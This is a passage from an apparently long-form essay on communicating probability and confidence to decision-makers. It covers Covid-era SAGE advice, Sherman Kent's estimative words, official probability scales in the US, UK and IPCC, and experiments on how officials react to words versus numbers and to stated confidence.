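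The spread of estimates did show Obama that the most confident people were those whose recent record best justified confidence, and that a senior official doubted whether that record applied. An average would have hidden this. A leader can use both the spread and a combined estimate if an adviser presents them together: "Our combined estimate is about 70 percent. Individual estimates run from 40 to 95, everyone has seen the same evidence, and we don't expect better evidence soon." Without a combined figure, the leader has to work one out during the meeting and can easily settle on "fifty-fifty."

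### Covid-19: one agreed view

British scientists in 2020 tried to spare ministers that problem. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a changing group of outside experts and government scientists, first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January. Its minutes gave ministers a consensus statement, a practice that went back to a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of England's deputy chief medical officers, defended the practice by arguing that a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would ask which expert to listen to and then decide based on one person's view.

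Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SAGE's modeling subgroup, thought the consensus approach put too little weight on minority views, and that a single view gives policymakers too few options and steers their decisions in a particular direction. Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, judged in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) that the approach had been effective on balance. One participant said it caused a delay of two days at most. But she found that the minutes had left out dissenting opinions and had given confidence ratings only occasionally. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, agreed that the scientists should have used such ratings from the beginning. He and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, described the range of opinion to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in person, which helped only the people who were in the room or saw a record of the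 briefing.

The ratings would still have left some ambiguity. The Government Office for Science (2024), which supported SAGE, defended the minutes in its closing submission to the inquiry, citing those of 17 September 2020 as an example. In them the scientists say it is "certain" that more infections will lead to more hospital admissions and deaths, and then add "high confidence". They also expect, with "moderate confidence", that the epidemic's growth rate is higher than their latest estimates. A minister could take this to mean that the growth rate was only somewhat likely to be higher, or that it was very likely to be higher but the data were poor.

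SAGE sometimes gave clear figures, but these could mislead too. On 4 June 2020 it advised that standing one meter from another person carried two to ten times the risk of standing two meters away, with significant uncertainty. Ministers had to weigh the added risk against the cost of the two-meter rule to businesses, and Johnson relaxed the rule on 23 June. But a tenfold increase matters far less if the original risk is one in a million than if it is one in a hundred. On 11 June Vallance had written in his private notes that Johnson "finds relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand". An estimate of the number of extra infections would have been more useful to such a leader.

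### The reasonable worst case

British emergency planners also use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. By 29 January 2020, ministers and officials on the government's emergency committee had adopted one with more than 800,000 deaths. They told departments to start planning for it and arranged an exercise to rehearse the hardest decisions.

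The Government Office for Science argued that Vallance could reasonably conclude from this that ministers had heard his concerns and were taking them seriously. But ministers can plan for a scenario without thinking it likely. The word "realistically" might mean a 1 percent chance or a 30 percent chance. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publishing her findings, Hallett said all four UK governments knew that up to 80 percent of the population would be infected in the scenario. She found that they still failed to appreciate the level of risk, and called February 2020 "a lost month".

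If the scientists had given the worst-case scenario a probability and updated it each week, the government might have found the danger harder to set aside. As the virus spread, the scenario looked less like a remote possibility and more like what would happen if the government did nothing. By mid-March the scientists advised that continued growth would cause an unacceptable loss of life. The government announced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett cites modeling that suggests a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

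The form of the advice was only one cause of the delay, and probably not the largest. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* puts more weight on limited testing, poor surveillance, misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. No wording could have made up for the data the scientists lacked, and by 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates.

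The scientists were also slow to study lockdowns, which ministers eventually chose. John Edmunds, one of the modelers, told the inquiry that he and his colleagues had spent less time on them in early March than they should have, because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. When advisers leave out options they guess a leader won't tolerate, they make part of the decision themselves. Ministers could have avoided this by stating their aims clearly, but Hallett found that they had not.

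British ministers had planned for one worst-case scenario without enough urgency. In the autumn of the same year, they made the opposite mistake and presented others as if they were forecasts. They publicly cited a draft set of these scenarios to justify England's second lockdown. People took them as predictions, and the press and some politicians attacked the modelers when deaths and infections did not match. Kent had warned that leaders who receive worst-case estimates may either ignore a real danger or take fright.

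Clear advice did not always lead to action either. On 9 October Whitty and Vallance advised on a proposed three-tier system of local restrictions. They said that even the minimum measures in the highest tier would not stop the epidemic growing where it was rising fastest, and named two options that might. Vallance wrote that under the proposal "we are likely to see increasing numbers of cases". The government introduced the tiers five days later and had to impose a national lockdown on 5 November. Edmunds testified that the failure to control the second wave was not due to any lack of knowledge. Christina Pagel, a critic of the government's response, quotes this testimony.

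Ministers may have known the facts without grasping how quickly delay would make things worse. In July Vallance had noted that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". If infections double every four days, a week's delay multiplies them by more than three. An adviser can explain this without mentioning doubling times: "If we wait until next Friday, we expect more than three times as many new infections each day."

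### What famous cases can't settle

Historians know about the word "fair" because the invasion failed. If Kennedy had understood it as Gray meant it, or had misread it and the invasion had still succeeded, Gray would have had little reason to regret the word and Wyden little reason to ask him about it. Leaders may have understood vague phrases well enough in hundreds of other decisions, but nobody has collected those cases. So the cases here can't show how often vague advice does harm.

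Much of the evidence is also personal recollection. The Chiefs' memo does not contain the 30 percent figure, which became public many years later. Gray may have remembered it correctly, but he had a reason to prefer an account in which the Chiefs had judged the odds well and merely chosen the wrong word. The exchange with Bush comes from Hayden's memoir, and the Abbottabad figures come from interviews that participants gave after a success. The UK inquiry had better evidence, including minutes, emails and Vallance's notes from the time, but its figure of 23,000 deaths comes from a model of a lockdown that did not happen.

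Knowing the outcomes also affects how we judge these cases. If bin Laden had moved out a month before the raid, the analyst who said 95 percent would now look overconfident and Morell would look wise, on the same evidence. Each leader made the decision only once, so nobody can know what Kennedy would have done if told "30 percent", or Obama if given a single combined figure.

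## How people read probability words, and the official scales built to fix them

Surveys can measure how often people take the same probability phrase to mean different things, which famous cases can't show. A researcher asks a few hundred people what percentage a phrase brings to mind and compares their answers. Governments have tried to give these phrases set meanings through official scales. Sherman Kent drew up an early one after readers misread the Yugoslav estimate.

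### Kent's table and the word "possible"

Kent and Max Foster began with 11 phrases that seemed to express 11 degrees of likelihood, and attached odds to each. They soon gave this up because their evidence was never good enough for such fine distinctions, and no reader could have worked out the exact odds from the words. They started again from the odds and kept only five levels. Kent called everything between certainty and impossibility "the general area of possibility", and divided it as follows. The last column is calculated from his figures.

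| Kent's phrase | Chance | Give or take about | Resulting band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 | 2–12% |

The table has no phrase for a 15 percent chance, which would have justified an immediate shutdown in the hypothetical case of the faulty AI service.

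Kent's explanation of "unlikely", which he treated as a synonym for "probably not", doesn't quite fit the table either. He told readers that it meant odds of about three to one against, or a 25 percent chance, which is within the table's band of 20 to 40 percent but below its center of 30 percent. The difference is small, but it shows how hard it is to use such words consistently, even for the person who defined them.

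Kent wanted "possible" to cover anything neither certain nor impossible, so the word could not convey specific odds. At a racetrack, he wrote, it is possible for any of ten horses to win, even one with three legs. He wanted estimators to save the word for important matters whose likelihood they could not judge, as a signal to leaders to make contingency plans. His first rule was therefore never to modify "possible", and "serious possibility" broke it. The same rule applied to "conceivable", "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps".

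Kent knew that ordinary speakers often use "possible" for a low chance, below 40, 30 or 20 percent. Other intelligence specialists used it differently. Photo-interpreters, for example, called a building a "possible" missile shelter when that seemed more likely than any other use they had considered, which was close to what Kent meant by "probable". The meaning of "possible" is still unsettled, and a contributor to The Cipher Brief recently proposed defining it as 30 to 50 percent.

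### Which words people agree on

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (David Wark, 1964) examined how people understood probability words, whereas Kent's table recorded what he thought they should mean. Wark sent a questionnaire to US intelligence offices and a simpler one to policy staffs at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The 240 analysts and 63 policy officers who replied matched phrases to percentages in steps of ten. Wark counted a phrase as agreed if at least 70 percent of people came within ten points of the most common answer. The analysts agreed on 16 of the 41 phrases he gave them.

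| Phrase | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers' most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| We believe | 70% | 55% | 70% | 54% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

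"Likely", "good chance" and "better than even chance" also passed. The failures included "might", "could", "apparently" and "suggests". The analysts' answers for "serious possibility" formed two peaks and ranged from about 25 to 95 percent, so the disagreement on Kent's board in 1951 was not unusual. "We believe" did little better, although the agencies used it for their main judgments on Cuba in 1962 and Soviet fears in 1984.

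Policy officers usually gave lower figures than analysts. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90 percent among analysts and 80 percent among policy officers. This suggests that policy officers may take a warning in words to mean a lower probability than the analysts intended.

Wark's results have limitations. He recorded a range as its midpoint, so someone who agreed with Kent that "possibly" could mean anything from 10 to 90 percent would have counted as answering 50. He also defined agreement generously. Someone who reads "unlikely" as 10 percent counts as agreeing with someone who reads it as 30, although the second reading implies three times the risk. Wark also suspected that many people who disliked putting numbers on words had not replied.

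*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, cites evidence that people differ a lot in how they read probability words. It also cites evidence that each person tends to read a given word in much the same way each time, though some studies dispute this. An adviser might therefore learn how one president reads "likely", but could not assume that everyone in a cabinet reads it the same way.

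People seem to differ most over what words for low chances mean. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 members of the public to interpret four phrases as used in US intelligence reports. The spread of their answers (the standard deviation) was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for crisis warnings, because advisers often have to describe a grave event that will probably not happen.

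Professionals also have trouble with words for very high and very low probabilities. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each percentage fitted each of eight phrases. The best-fitting figure for "remote chance" averaged 23 percent, slightly higher than the 19 percent for "very unlikely". "Very likely" averaged 83 percent and "almost certainly" 84 percent. The analysts' answers varied so much that a few unusual ones could have moved these averages. Even so, a leader who hears "remote chance" from one adviser and "very unlikely" from another can't assume that the first adviser thinks the event is less likely.

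Readers also interpret probability words differently depending on the subject. Ho and colleagues suggest that patients may read "unlikely" differently for the side effects of an ordinary painkiller than for those of an experimental treatment for a deadly disease. Readers can also take a phrase as advice. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

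### Three official scales

*Words or numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2020) notes that intelligence agencies adopted official policies on stating probability after the intelligence failure over Iraqi weapons that led to the 2003 war. The US National Intelligence Council first published a list that ranked its terms but gave no percentages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) added percentages in directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Britain's Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), grew out of a scale Defence Intelligence staff developed in the early 2000s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a scale that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

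| US directive ICD 203 | UK Probability Yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40 to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
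| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95 to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

These appear to be the current versions as of 2026. ODNI has amended its directive since 2015, but only on analysts' training and the official who hears their complaints. FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed no replacement in July 2026. The British guidance dates from March 2025. The IPCC has kept its 2010 scale even though, as Janzwood noted in *Confident, likely, or both*, critics complained that authors applied it inconsistently. The panel is preparing its seventh assessment and doesn't seem to have issued a new scale for it.

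The scales define "unlikely" very differently. An American analyst may use it for a 40 percent chance, which a British analyst would call a "realistic possibility" and an IPCC author "about as likely as not". The IPCC's bands overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". An IPCC author may therefore use "unlikely" for a 2 percent chance, which an American analyst would call "almost no chance".

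Such differences could change a decision. In the AI service case, the threshold for shutting down at once instead of waiting a day was about 9 percent. "Highly unlikely" on the British scale means a chance above that threshold, but "very unlikely" on either of the other scales could mean a chance above or below it.

The British scale has also changed. An earlier Defence Intelligence version, which Ho and colleagues reproduce, defined "unlikely" as 15 to 20 percent and "realistic possibility" as 25 to 50 percent. A 30 percent chance used to be a "realistic possibility" and is now "unlikely". Someone comparing an old report with a new one could mistake the change in definitions for a fall in the danger.

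"Realistic possibility" is also the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to ban. Like him, the UK government wants to stop analysts from writing that something "might happen" without making clear how likely it is. Its yardstick does give "realistic possibility" a numerical range, but has no term for an exactly even chance, because that range stops just short of 50 percent and "likely" starts at about 55.

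Wide bands can also hide changes. ODNI tells writers of daily crisis reports to note any change in their judgments, but the chance of an attack can more than double, from 21 to 44 percent, and the correct word on the American scale is still "unlikely."

The three bodies also treat confidence differently. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, that combination had confused senior readers. British analysts rate confidence separately as high, moderate or low, and state the basis for the rating. IPCC authors may give a probability without a confidence level only if their confidence is "high" or "very high". A probability given alone therefore implies at least high confidence in an IPCC report, but not in an American one.

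### Printing a key, or putting the number in the sentence

A scale only helps readers who know what it says. David Budescu and colleagues tested this using sentences from IPCC reports, in studies summarized by Wintle and colleagues. In one study, some participants had a link to the IPCC's table, while others saw the percentages in brackets after each probability phrase. Those with the link opened it about one time in eight. On average, 27 percent of interpretations matched the scale in the group with the link, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw the brackets.

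In another of Budescu's studies, 21 percent of best estimates fell inside the official band when readers had no table, 19 percent when they had one, and 30 percent when the numbers were in the sentence. On average, readers took "unlikely" to mean 44 percent and "likely" to mean 54 percent, only ten points apart, although IPCC authors use the two words for opposite judgments.

The IPCC's overlapping bands may have been part of the trouble, so Wintle and colleagues used the American scale, whose bands do not overlap. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight sentences from intelligence reports. For each sentence, they gave the lowest, highest and best figure they thought the writers had in mind. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone answered 1 to 15 percent for a phrase that officially meant 5 to 20 percent,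 the two ranges shared 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of about 53 percent.

| How participants saw the scale | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the mouse pointed at the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets in the sentence | 66% | 82% |

Only 47 percent of the people with the link to the table opened it, and they did so for an average of two sentences out of eight. A similar share said they had used the pop-up, although the instructions had pointed it out. Even among people who opened the table at least once, the average overlap was only 44 percent. A printed key is therefore better than nothing, but a leader in a hurry is unlikely to get much from it.

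Printing the range in brackets in the same sentence worked far better, but nearly one in five best estimates still fell outside it. Some people may have doubted that the writers meant the numbers literally, or relied on their own reading of the word instead.

The order of word and number seems to matter. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to think of outcomes at or beyond the far end of what was possible. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the right one. An adviser who uses both should probably put the number first.

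Brackets can also create a new misunderstanding. In "very unlikely (5–20%)", the range is the official definition of the phrase, but the analyst might think the chance is 7 percent, or 18. A reader could easily mistake the range for the analyst's own margin of doubt, and would then learn less than the analyst knows. It is better to give the analyst's own figure or range. When there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly prefer a specific range, such as 90 to 95 percent, to the words on the IPCC's scale.

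From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit under Alan Barnes put numbers beside the probability words in its reports, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Barnes reported that the unit's analysts resisted at first because they feared percentages would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments. This account comes from the man who ran the trial, but it shows that analysts can work this way.

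### Building a scale from readers' usage

An agency could define each probability phrase by what readers already take it to mean, instead of teaching them an official meaning. Ho and colleagues tried two ways to do this. In the simpler one, they asked people for the best figure for each phrase, then set the boundary between neighboring phrases at the figure people gave equally often for both. For example, if 15 percent was as common an answer for "very unlikely" as for "unlikely", the boundary was 15 percent. The other method also used the range of figures that each person thought a phrase could cover.

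For climate science, researchers used the answers of more than 300 Americans to match probability words to numerical ranges, then tested those ranges on people in Britain and Australia. Although participants could look at the IPCC's table, about a quarter of their best estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges, compared with 40 to 50 percent for the new ones.

The results were stronger for intelligence analysts. The researchers built lists from the 34 Canadians' answers and tested them on 27 British analysts. The British analysts' readings matched the better of the new lists 79 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the US list and 56 percent for the British one. For most phrases, though, they agreed more with the US list than with the British one. Both groups were very small and consisted of people who write such reports, not the leaders who receive them.

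Defining probability words by how people already read them also creates problems. One of the new climate lists defined "likely" as 40 to 75 percent because people had read the word that way, so an author could call an event "likely" while giving it only a 40 percent chance. The same list defined "very unlikely" as 0 to 15 percent, which blurs the distinctions between small chances that a leader facing a rare disaster needs most. The IPCC's bands separate a chance below 1 percent from one below 10 percent.

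### Readers who had nothing to decide

Almost none of the people in these studies advised or led a government. Wark's 63 policy officers came closest, but they filled in their form more than sixty years ago. Wintle and colleagues recruited people who had signed up to hear about a research project. Participants who were better with numbers kept somewhat closer to the official scale. Vallance's notes on Boris Johnson suggest that leaders vary in this skill too.

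The participants also weren't in a crisis. Time pressure might make a leader rely more on a first impression of a word, or demand a figure at once. These surveys can't show which is more common. They also can't show how much harm a misreading does, because they asked people what a phrase meant, not what they would do about it.

Unlike survey participants, leaders can ask what a word means, as the chairman of the Policy Planning Staff asked Kent, and they may hear from the same advisers every day. But familiarity may not be enough to prevent misunderstanding. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that even weather forecasters, who are trained to tie certain phrases to certain numbers, disagree as much as other people about what those phrases mean in a different context.

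In a crisis, advisers give much of their advice aloud, and a leader who is listening can't see a number in brackets or click on a link, so an adviser who wants the leader to hear a number will have to say it.

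## Experiments on officials: what numbers and confidence statements change

A leader who hears "65 percent" instead of "likely" may understand the adviser better but make a worse decision if the number makes a rough judgment sound scientific. Lowenthal and the National Intelligence Council both gave this as a reason to avoid numbers. In their 2017 study of probabilistic precision, Friedman and colleagues tested this concern on 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online.

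The officials were studying at two American military colleges for mid-career staff. About 62 percent were active-duty US officers, mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents. Another 13 percent were foreign officers, and the rest were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

### The same raid in words and in numbers

The first group of 208 officials read three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some officials got every probability in words and others got numbers. Each proposal also came in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version. In the neutral version of the rescue, the Islamic State group (ISIS) is holding three American aid workers, whom US intelligence has traced to a compound in Manbij, Syria.

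| What the analysts judged | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 65% |
| If so, special forces can bring them out alive | Very likely | 80% |
| ISIS will wound or kill US soldiers | Even chance | 50% |
| The raid will accidentally wound or kill civilians | Unlikely | 35% |
| ISIS will kill the hostages if the raid fails | Almost certainly | 95% |

The officials then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

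Across all three proposals, numbers lowered these officials' support for acting by an average of 0.10 points. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). If numbers had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about half the time. Working back from the p-value suggests that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 0.2. This sample suggests that numbers did not make officials much keener to act, but it doesn't show that numbers made them more cautious.

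The second group, 199 officials at the other college, read only the neutral version of the rescue. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Both differences are large on a seven-point scale and unlikely to be due to chance.

The two groups of officials responded similarly to the same text, although their overall results look inconsistent. Numbers lowered support for the neutral version of the raid by 0.92 points in the first group, 0.81 in the second and 0.98 among online readers. But the first group's answers on the drone strike and the military aid hardly changed on average, while online readers became more cautious about all three proposals, by 0.45 points overall. Among officials, the evidence that numbers encourage caution comes almost entirely from one story about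 hostages.

### What is left of the worry about false assurance

Friedman and colleagues found no sign of any form of false assurance they tested for. Numbers did not raise support for the optimistic versions, and they lowered support most for the neutral ones. Readers given numbers were more willing to wait. They were also slightly, though not significantly, more confident in their decisions, which makes it unlikely that the numbers had simply confused them.

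The experiment tested numbers under more favorable conditions than some briefings would offer. In both versions, the analysts stress that their judgments are subjective and rest on incomplete information. The experiment therefore can't show how a leader would react to an adviser who says "65 percent" without that warning.

The words and the numbers may also have implied different odds. The researchers chose numbers from the middle of each phrase's band on a seven-step scale, so "unlikely" became 35 percent. But an older review, which they used elsewhere in the study, found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean 16 percent, "likely" 69 percent and "very likely" 85 percent. Someone who read the words that way would have seen a 59 percent chance of rescuing the hostages and a 16 percent chance of harming civilians, compared with 52 percent and 35 percent in the numerical version. Some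 of the extra caution may therefore have come from the worse odds rather than from the use of numbers.

This makes the result harder to interpret but no less useful. A leader who receives an official phrase instead of the analysts' figure may become too optimistic, as Kennedy did from "a fair chance".

Numbers can also make people less cautious. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Words or Numbers? How Framing Uncertainties Affects Risk Assessment and Decision-Making* (2025), people priced an uncertain prospect lower when its chances were described in words rather than numbers, if those chances were medium or high. At high chances, the prices people set after reading words were also further from the prospect's expected value. In the hostage story, by contrast, numbers made a gamble look worse. Perhaps numbers bring people's judgments closer to what the odds justify, in either direction,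 though neither experiment tested this directly.

### When people have to produce the numbers

The skeptics have a better case when it comes to producing an estimate like the 65 percent. In their second experiment, Friedman and colleagues gave the same 208 officials, and a separate online group, 35 questions about world affairs. Thirty were factual, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and five were forecasts. Some people answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certainly".

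To compare phrases and percentages fairly, the researchers converted both to the same few values before scoring them. The officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used words. Among online participants, the gap was 11 percent. Other ways of converting the phrases reduced the officials' gap to between 6 and 11 percent.

The cause was overconfidence. Officials who used percentages gave answers that averaged 26 points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for those who used phrases. An adviser who is right 80 percent of the time would score 0.16 by saying 80 percent each time and about 0.18 by saying 95 percent, which is also 14 percent worse.

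The researchers suggest that an analyst who is nearly sure but wants to leave some room for doubt may start at 100 percent and come down to 95. When choosing among phrases, the same analyst may settle on "very likely", which covers much lower chances. A coarse scale can therefore protect people from their own overconfidence. Some people may also have avoided "remote" and "almost certainly" because they thought the words were more extreme than the scale's definitions, in which case their good scores were partly luck.

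The least accurate people were affected most. Without the least accurate quarter, the officials' gap fell from 14 percent to 5 percent. Among people who scored better than the median, there was no significant difference between words and numbers. Friedman and colleagues therefore expect professional analysts to be less affected, and think training could reduce the problem. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, two minutes of training made officials significantly less overconfident, which supports their view on training.

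A crisis may not leave time to identify the weak estimators. If an engineer who ought to say 7 percent says 2 percent, a leader who must choose at once between shutting down the AI service and doing nothing will make the wrong choice. A vague phrase would only hide the mistake, so it is better to ask several people for figures separately and find out why they differ.

### Three parts of confidence in one paragraph

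Only the probability varied in the 2017 scenarios. Friedman and Zeckhauser also wanted to know whether officials would notice the three parts of confidence: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 officials at the National War College in Washington. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and a proposal to restrict air travel because of a reported bomb plot.

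In this rescue, a rebel group is holding five Americans. Analysts can tell that the rebels use a certain rural compound but have trouble confirming that the hostages are inside. The raid would meet armed resistance, and the rebels might move the hostages if the government waits. The next paragraph contained four details that the researchers varied independently:

- the chance that the hostages are in the compound is 60 or 75 percent
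- the analysts have "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence
- they disagree minimally or significantly about the chance
- they think their assessment could change substantially with more investigation, or that it would not

Officials then rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale. The table gives Friedman and Zeckhauser's figures for how far each change moved the average answer across the three scenarios.

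| Change in the text | Leaders should approve the proposal | Leaders should first gather more information | Acting now is ethically problematic | Acting would be hard to defend in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| More reliable evidence | +0.25 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Less disagreement | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Estimate less likely to change | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

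Officials reacted to all four details at once, without special instructions. The effect of reliable evidence on their approval was a little less certain than the effects of the other details (p = 0.06), and the last two figures in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Some of the smaller effects become borderline under other statistical methods.

Each part of confidence affected the officials' support about as much as a change of five to seven percentage points in probability. If the effects add up, changing all three parts from bad to good would raise support by 0.91 points, slightly more than raising the probability by 15 percentage points. An adviser who gives a careful percentage without describing the evidence behind it leaves out much of the information these officials used.

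Officials also used different parts of a confidence statement for different judgments, much as theory suggests they should. Whether the estimate might change mattered most to their choice between acting and waiting, and hardly at all to their ethical judgments. The reliability of the evidence mattered most to whether they thought they could defend the action in public.

The officials did not follow the simple arithmetic when judging whether to wait, though. When analysts thought their estimate could change, disagreement among them made almost no difference to the officials' wish for more information. When analysts thought it would not change, that wish averaged 5.01 if they disagreed and 4.31 if they agreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this a sensible two-step rule, in which officials first ask whether waiting will teach them anything and, if it won't, still hesitate when the experts are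 divided. But, as in the AI service case, waiting has little value if further study won't change the estimate. Even 4.31 is above the midpoint of the scale, so officials leaned toward more investigation when the analysts agreed and expected to learn little from it. An adviser who thinks waiting will not help should probably say so explicitly and explain what would be lost by waiting.

The air travel scenario is the closest to a warning about a disaster that probably won't happen. Officials read that there was a 10 or a 25 percent chance that the bomb plot was real. Their average support for restrictions was 2.7, compared with 4.9 for the rescue and 4.2 for the drone strike. Raising the probability from 10 to 25 percent multiplies the expected harm by two and a half, while raising it from 60 to 75 percent increases the harm by a quarter. The published results average across the scenarios,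 so they don't show whether officials gave the increase from 10 to 25 percent the extra weight it deserved.

Advisers must also be able to tell the three parts apart. In a companion survey, 1,000 people with no special training made ten political forecasts each and rated all three parts for each forecast. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and the differences followed a pattern. For example, they thought they had good evidence about whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election but that reasonable people could disagree about it. This result weakens the National Intelligence University's objection that such distinctions only confuse analysts.

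### Labels without reasons

Friedman and Zeckhauser described each part in a plain sentence, whereas real reports often give only "low confidence". Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested the official style on readers of reports about three overseas military operations. A numerical range in the text or a table of definitions helped readers understand the probability phrases but did not improve their understanding of confidence. Readers neither gave wider ranges when confidence was low nor adjusted their decisions about the operations in the right way.

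In her last experiment, with 510 people, Duke also explained where the analysts' uncertainty came from. People's approval of an operation then matched the stated level of confidence more closely. This supports how Hayden briefed Bush on the Syrian reactor, when he stated "low confidence" and gave the reason for it.

A verbal statement of confidence can also have side effects. People may choose more cautiously when they see it alongside a numerical range, according to earlier research that *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) set out to check.

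### Does admitting doubt cost the adviser trust?

Advisers may withhold their doubts for fear that a leader will stop listening. Most research on how expressing doubt affects trust concerns the public's trust in scientists and governments. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) reviewed it for health officials in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* and found that the effect depends on the kind of doubt. Numerical ranges, especially narrow ones, usually leave credibility unchanged or improve it. Open disagreement among experts often reduces it. A scientist who called an estimate of long Covid's prevalence "of limited significance" lost trust, perhaps because he seemed to be dismissing his own figure.

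*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports a series of experiments, including one on the BBC News website. A vague remark such as "there is some uncertainty around this estimate" tended to lower trust more than a numerical range did, though the effects were small. An adviser who says "between 5 and 10 percent" tells a leader more than one who says "we can't be sure", and probably loses less trust.

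Other trials found that disclosing uncertainty can reduce trust. Schneider and colleagues reported in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) that people trusted information about eye protection against Covid-19 less when they learned that the evidence was of low quality. In the paired trials of *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, Norwegians found a plain-language summary less trustworthy when it included a margin of error, but the effect among Americans was not significant. Some loss of trust is appropriate, since people should rely less on weak evidence. But a leader may also discount the adviser's next warning, even if it is better founded.

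The listener's existing beliefs may matter too. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that people trusted a source less for admitting doubt about evidence that supported their views, and more for admitting doubt about evidence that contradicted them. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such difference. If Dries and colleagues are right, an adviser who qualifies the case for a strike will lose the most trust with a leader who already wants one, even though that leader most needs to hear the qualification.

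Most of these studies measured trust once, before the outcome was known. Two vaccine experiments also measured how people reacted after learning the outcome. In December 2020, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave some of their 2,165 participants a range for the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine. The range did not make people doubt the figures or refuse the vaccine. When the results proved worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence than those who had not. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux and colleagues, 2022) found that trust in a government spokesperson fell less after disappointing news if the first announcement had admitted uncertainty.

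This is closer to an adviser's position, because a leader usually learns what happened and remembers who said what. If the event happens, an adviser who put its chance at "between 5 and 20 percent" can keep more credibility than one who said it would not happen. But Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on the effects of admitting uncertainty repeatedly, as an adviser must in a long crisis.

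### Serving politicians

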